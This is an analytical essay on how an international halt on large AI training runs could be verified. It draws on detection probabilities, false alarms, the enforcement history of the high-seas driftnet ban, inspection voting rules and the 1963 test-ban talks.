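The suspicion in the first column comes from a government's view of its rival. No instrument can measure it, and governments will disagree about it. An official who starts at 50% suspicion needs a search with 99% detection to become as confident as a colleague who starts at 10% and relies on a search with 90% detection. Two governments can therefore fully accept the same inspection report and still disagree about whether it shows compliance.

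The detection probability is also uncertain. If detection rates of 90% and 50% seem equally likely, the average is 70%, and a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of cheating from 10% to about 3%.

### Combining checks

A violation escapes detection only if every check misses it. If the checks are independent, the chance of that is the product of their miss rates. Three independent checks that each miss 30% of violations would together miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

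Checks that share a weakness do much worse. Suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a single cause that defeats all three checks, such as a site too small to stand out. The three checks together then miss about 20% of violations, over seven times as many as simple multiplication gives. A fourth check with the same weakness would hardly help.

Many of the checks on AI chips share weaknesses. Satellite images, aerial photographs and power records become less useful as a site gets smaller. A host government may control the electricity records, the building permits and the inspectors' visas. Location checks and signed activity logs can both fail if someone extracts a chip's secret key. Soviet whaling had catch reports and inspectors on board, but the ministry that wanted the whales caught controlled both.

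Combinations of checks are most useful when evading one makes another more likely to succeed. A developer could split a run among thousands of small sites to avoid detection by satellite, but would then need more technicians, any of whom might report the run. A single small site with loyal staff is hard to rule out because it avoids both problems.

### Detecting a run in time

A 20% chance of detection each month gives a 74% chance of detection within six months (1 − 0.8⁶). That includes discoveries on the last day, when it may be too late to stop the run. If the parties need two months to confirm a finding and act on it, only discoveries in the first four months help, and the chance of stopping the run in time is at most 59%.

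How strongly a clean year suggests compliance also depends on the length of the run. With the same 20% monthly chance of detection, inspectors would have had a 93% chance of finding a secret project that lasted all year, so twelve clean months are good evidence against one. They are weak evidence against a one-month run, which had only a 20% chance of detection. The true chance for the shorter run may be somewhat higher, since building the site beforehand or using the model afterward could leave traces.

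### False alarms

The search described so far never flags an innocent site, but real searches do. Suppose there are 30,000 sites, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and a check wrongly flags 1% of them. Inspectors then have 300 innocent sites to investigate. If there are also three hidden clusters, and the check has a 90% chance of flagging each, fewer than one in a hundred flagged sites contains a hidden cluster.

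A second, independent check with the same error rates would clear all but about three of the 300 innocent sites, and nearly half of the remaining suspects would be guilty. But inspectors would pursue a hidden cluster only if it failed both checks, so the probability of detecting it would drop from 90% to 81%. Inspectors could instead pursue any site that fails either check, which would raise the detection probability to 99% and the number of innocent suspects to about 600.

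Investigators can get some of both benefits by starting with a cheap check that flags too many sites, then narrowing the list with more expensive checks. They would have to narrow it a lot to stay within the 20 challenge inspections per country that the MIRI draft allows each year.

### How the driftnet ban came about

A driftnet hangs near the surface and entangles whatever swims into it. Some were 48 kilometres long or more, according to *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225* (1989). A memo filed with *1990 Observations of the Taiwanese High Seas Driftnet Fisheries*, a joint Taiwanese and American report, put the Japanese fleet at 400 to 500 boats each season, with another 100 to 200 from Taiwan and South Korea in the same area.

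South Pacific countries acted first, concluding the *Convention for the Prohibition of Fishing with Long Driftnets* in November 1989. It defines a driftnet as a net, or combination of nets, more than 2.5 kilometres long. The convention also covers boats and aircraft that search for the fish, carry the catch or bring fuel and food to the fishing vessels. The equivalent in a halt would be a ban on supplying chips or power to a forbidden run.

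Resolution 46/215 (UN General Assembly, 1991) called on all countries to halve large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by the end of June 1992 and stop it by the end of that year. It placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep using driftnets. Some members had reviewed the best available data and could not conclude that driftnets did no serious harm, and the Assembly treated that as a reason for a ban. The resolution doesn't specify how long a net must be to count as large-scale, but bodies such as the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission later set the threshold at 2.5 kilometres.

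The Assembly asked members to report violations to the Secretary-General. It reaffirmed the importance of compliance in *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 48/445* (1993), and three years later it was still urging some members to do more (*Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing*, 1996).

General Assembly resolutions aren't legally binding, so the main threat of punishment came from the United States. Under a 1992 law, once American officials name a country whose vessels or citizens use large driftnets on the high seas, the government must close American ports to that country's driftnet vessels and start talks within 30 days. If the talks don't succeed within 90 days, the president must ban imports of that country's fish and sport fishing equipment.

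### What the patrols found

Canada, Japan, Russia and the United States set up the North Pacific Anadromous Fish Commission (NPAFC) in 1993 to protect salmon on the high seas, and South Korea joined later. Its members coordinate patrols against driftnets. NPAFC's *Detected and Apprehended HSDN Vessels* lists 50 salmon driftnet vessels detected between 1993 and 2025, of which the authorities caught 22. Patrols found 37 of the 50 before 2000 and only one after 2016, in 2018.

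The National Marine Fisheries Service's *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2016) gives a separate count of driftnet vessels fishing for any species, which may include the same vessel more than once.

| Years | Salmon driftnet vessels detected | Sightings of all driftnet vessels | Driftnet vessels caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 2003–2005 | 1 | 65 | 7 |
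| 2006 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| 2007–2008 | 1 | 71 | 9 |
| 2009–2016 | 8 | 11 | 5 |

Driftnet sightings peaked in 2006, but compliance that year would have looked perfect to anyone who checked only the salmon figures. The crews had mostly switched to squid, sharks and tuna. Of the 21 driftnet vessels that patrols intercepted from 2003 onwards, only three had salmon on board. Inspectors could misjudge compliance with a halt in the same way if they looked for one kind of training run after developers had moved to another.

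The rise in sightings is also hard to interpret. Until 2005, most patrols took place in summer. That year Japan sent one to the far northwest in September and October, and it accounted for 11 of the year's 18 sightings. The National Marine Fisheries Service doesn't know whether driftnet fishing increased in 2006 and 2007 or whether patrols had discovered an autumn fishery that already existed. If it already existed, the reports from earlier autumns were clean because few people had been looking.

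Starting in 2009, sightings fell to three or fewer a year. The agency thinks driftnet fishing probably declined, but it also thinks the remaining crews learned to avoid patrols and hide at the edges of legal fleets.

### How much an empty patrol proves

NPAFC's *Enforcement Activities* says that finding no illegal fishing in 2015 "confirms" that patrols are a strong deterrent. When patrols again found no driftnets in 2020, the commission was more careful, saying that this "may indicate" a reduction in illegal activity, according to the Cordova Times. The cautious wording is better because patrols would also find nothing if crews had learned to avoid them.

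The strength of the evidence also depends on the amount of patrolling. In 1993 the members spent over 1,400 ship-days at sea and found six vessels, or about one for every 233 ship-days. In 2023 they spent 105 ship-days. If driftnet vessels had been as common and as easy to find as in 1993, patrols would still have had about a 64% chance of finding none that year. Several clean years are better evidence. For 2020, 2023 and 2024 together, with 501 ship-days, that chance would have been about 12%.

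This calculation ignores aircraft and satellites, which probably make a modern ship-day more productive. It also assumes that crews behave as they did in 1993. On balance, the ban seems to have worked in the North Pacific, where hundreds of boats once fished with driftnets openly and nobody has reported a salmon driftnetter since 2018.

### Inspectors from both sides

China is legally responsible for Chinese-flagged driftnet vessels on the high seas, which could have made American patrols useless against them. In December 1993, China and the United States agreed on procedures for boarding each other's suspected vessels, and China began sending officers to sail on US Coast Guard ships. By 2016 it had sent 103 officers, and the cooperation had led to action against 18 vessels.

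The last case in the salmon list shows how this worked. On 11 June 2018 an American aircraft spotted the Chinese vessel *Run Da*. A US Coast Guard ship with Chinese officers on board questioned the crew by radio before boarding, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese, U.S. Coast Guards Team Up for Driftnet Bust*. The officers boarded on 16 June and found 80 tons of salmon, and the captain admitted using nets up to 5.6 miles long. On 21 June the Americans handed the vessel to a Chinese patrol ship, which took it to China for prosecution.

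Mixed teams would be useful in a halt for the same reason, since a government can't easily dismiss evidence that its own officers collected. But the *Run Da* belonged to a private crew that China was willing to prosecute. Chinese or American officers would be in a much harder position if the violator were their own government. The agreement in force in 2016 was due to expire at the end of 2019, and the US Coast Guard's list of partners for the 2026 patrol doesn't include China (Seapower's *U.S. Coast Guard, Canadian Forces, International Partners Conclude Operation North Pacific Guard*, 2026).

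Five days passed between the sighting of the *Run Da* and the boarding, and other crews have used such delays to get rid of evidence. In 2014 a Canadian aircraft spotted a suspected driftnet vessel. By the time American officers investigated, the crew had thrown 3.3 kilometres of net overboard during the night. The officers still found half a ton of net-marked salmon in the freezer. Someone who deleted a training run before inspectors arrived might leave much less evidence.

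### Oceans where few people looked

The North Pacific had regular patrols. Other waters had far fewer, and there a lack of reports said little about compliance.

The United States named Italy as a driftnet violator in 1996. Italy avoided sanctions by agreeing to stop, but its exporters had to document that certain fish had not come from large driftnets. American officials dropped the requirement in 2015, after receiving no documented sightings of Italian violations on the high seas from 2009 to 2014 and a letter from the Italian government certifying that there were none. But environmental groups were still reporting large driftnets on docks and boats in Italian ports. Those nets didn't prove that anyone had used them illegally, but they were a good reason to search harder before accepting the letter.

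The failure is clearer in the Indian Ocean. In 2009 Iran told the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission that it had 752 driftnet vessels working outside its own waters. Pakistani boats routinely used nets of 10 to 12 kilometres. The commission banned nets longer than 2.5 kilometres in 2009 and planned to assess the ban in 2012. It postponed the assessment to 2013, and by the end of 2014 nobody had paid for one. The United States received no reports of illegal driftnet fishing there in 2014 or 2015, and the National Marine Fisheries Service still described the worldwide moratorium as generally successful.

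### From a suspicion to a decision

Even a thorough inspection can usually establish only a suspected violation, which somebody then has to judge. The NPFC (2026), a separate commission that manages fish stocks such as squid in the North Pacific, reports that inspectors boarded almost 11% of active vessels in 2025. They found 21 potential violations in ten of their 66 inspections. During the 2026 patrol, officers on a Canadian ship found 52 potential violations in 30 inspections, according to National Fisherman. Officers on an American ship in the same operation reported three in eight boardings. The ships may have met different fleets, but some of the gap could come from how hard each crew looked.

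On the high seas, the flag State normally investigates these suspicions and sets any penalty. This can work quickly. In July 2016 American officers found inadequate catch records on the Taiwanese vessel *Quan Sheng Fa*, and within three weeks Taiwan had suspended its licence for two months. But if a government wanted the violation to happen, it would be judging its own conduct.

During a halt, a verifier who found a discrepancy would probably ask the owner to explain it, then request records, and then ask to visit. Each step needs a different level of suspicion. If missing a violation would be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If wrongly ending the halt would be as bad as missing a violation, the parties should be more than 50% sure of a violation before ending it.

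A refusal to cooperate is also evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the parties could make refusal itself a violation, and could presume that a party that refuses is hiding a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation (Baker and colleagues). How much suspicion a refusal justifies depends on how often honest governments refuse. If cheats refuse 80% of requests and honest governments refuse 10%, a refusal raises the probability that a government is cheating from 10% to 47%. That easily justifies a visit or a temporary stop to chip deliveries, but by the reasoning above it falls just short of justifying an end to the halt.

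### Who can block an inspection or a verdict

Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would decide what happens after a finding. Existing treaties offer several voting rules:

- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it.
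- Under the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which isn't yet in force, an inspection needs the support of at least 30 of the 51 council members.
- Under the MIRI draft, the council must agree by consensus.

The first rule would work much better than the other two for a council of two countries, because the accused country could not stop an inspection without its rival's vote. Under either of the other rules, it could stop one by withholding its own vote.

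When a fisheries organisation decides by consensus, a member can block a finding against its own vessel. In January 2020 a New Zealand military aircraft photographed the Russian vessel *Palmer* in Antarctic waters that were closed to fishing. Russia produced tracking data that placed the vessel hundreds of miles away. The commission that manages those waters needs every member's agreement to blacklist a vessel, and Russia refused, so the *Palmer* stayed off the list.

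Consensus protects a country from a hostile majority, and many countries would refuse to join an organisation without it. But it also means that a blacklist can leave out a vessel that nearly every member considers guilty. An empty list is even weaker evidence of compliance. The North Pacific salmon commission began work on a blacklist in 2021 and approved the first version, with no vessels on it, in 2025.

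Countries can also judge one another without waiting for consensus. In its 2026 report to Congress, the American fisheries agency named six countries for IUU fishing, including China and Russia (NOAA Fisheries' *Report on IUU Fishing, Bycatch, and Shark Catch*). It also decided that Grenada, Mexico and China had not done enough about problems it had identified in 2023. Such a finding can lead to port and import restrictions. The accused country can't veto the finding, but it can easily dismiss it as a rival's opinion. Under a halt, a panel of scientists might publish the facts without a vote, and each government could then decide how to respond.

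### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit some of the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides never resolved this disagreement, among others, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

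To see what the extra visits might have been worth, suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of them were tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. No seismologist could say whether a 55% chance was enough for a government to give up its own tests. As Daley points out, both three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

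The visits also posed a risk for the Soviet Union, which could not be sure that inspectors would look only for evidence of tests. Daley expects a similar problem with AI. Better analysis makes inspectors more likely to detect a violation, but also lets them learn more secrets from the same records. A government that limits access for this reason leaves more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand more access.

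Daley considers a more modest agreement than a halt, in which each side declares its large training runs in advance but may still carry them out. He thinks a country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to join even this agreement. Technical improvements can reduce the uncertainty a government has to accept, but they can't make it want the agreement.

### Whether AI checks could be good enough

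Baker and colleagues think their six layers of checks could eventually make states confident in verification. The layers that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation, but the technical ones still need substantial research. Harack and colleagues are similarly hopeful about verification at data centres, provided it gets a few years of serious work.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, because they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computation. They write that if inspectors can't find those sites, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

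Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different size of violation in mind. Baker and colleagues analyze only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. At the low end, 3,000 H100s running for three months perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. The table illustrates how much size could matter. Its detection rates are guesses, and it assumes that the checks are independent.

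| Check | Hidden site with 100,000 H100s | Hidden site with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 90% | 5% |
| Power records | 70% | 5% |
| Informants | 80% | 20% |
| Intelligence agencies | 50% | 20% |
| At least one of these | 99.7% | 42% |
| Suspicion after a clean search, starting from 10% | 0.03% | 6% |

The 99.7% is certainly too high, because some plans would defeat every check at once. If there is a 5% chance that a government could build a large underground site with a completely loyal staff, detection can't exceed 95%, and a clean search leaves a suspicion of at least 0.6%, which many governments might accept. For the small site, no reasonable change to the guesses would make a clean search convincing. So the optimists are probably right about a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and the sceptics about a limit of 10²⁴.

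Better training methods would move dangerous models from the first column towards the second. If efficiency kept tripling every year, then in a little over two years a month-long run that needs 100,000 H100s today would fit in a site too small for satellites to detect reliably. Only restrictions on research could delay this substantially. Confidence in a search that finds nothing therefore depends partly on enforcing those restrictions, and inspectors have no equivalent of a satellite image or a power meter for detecting banned research.
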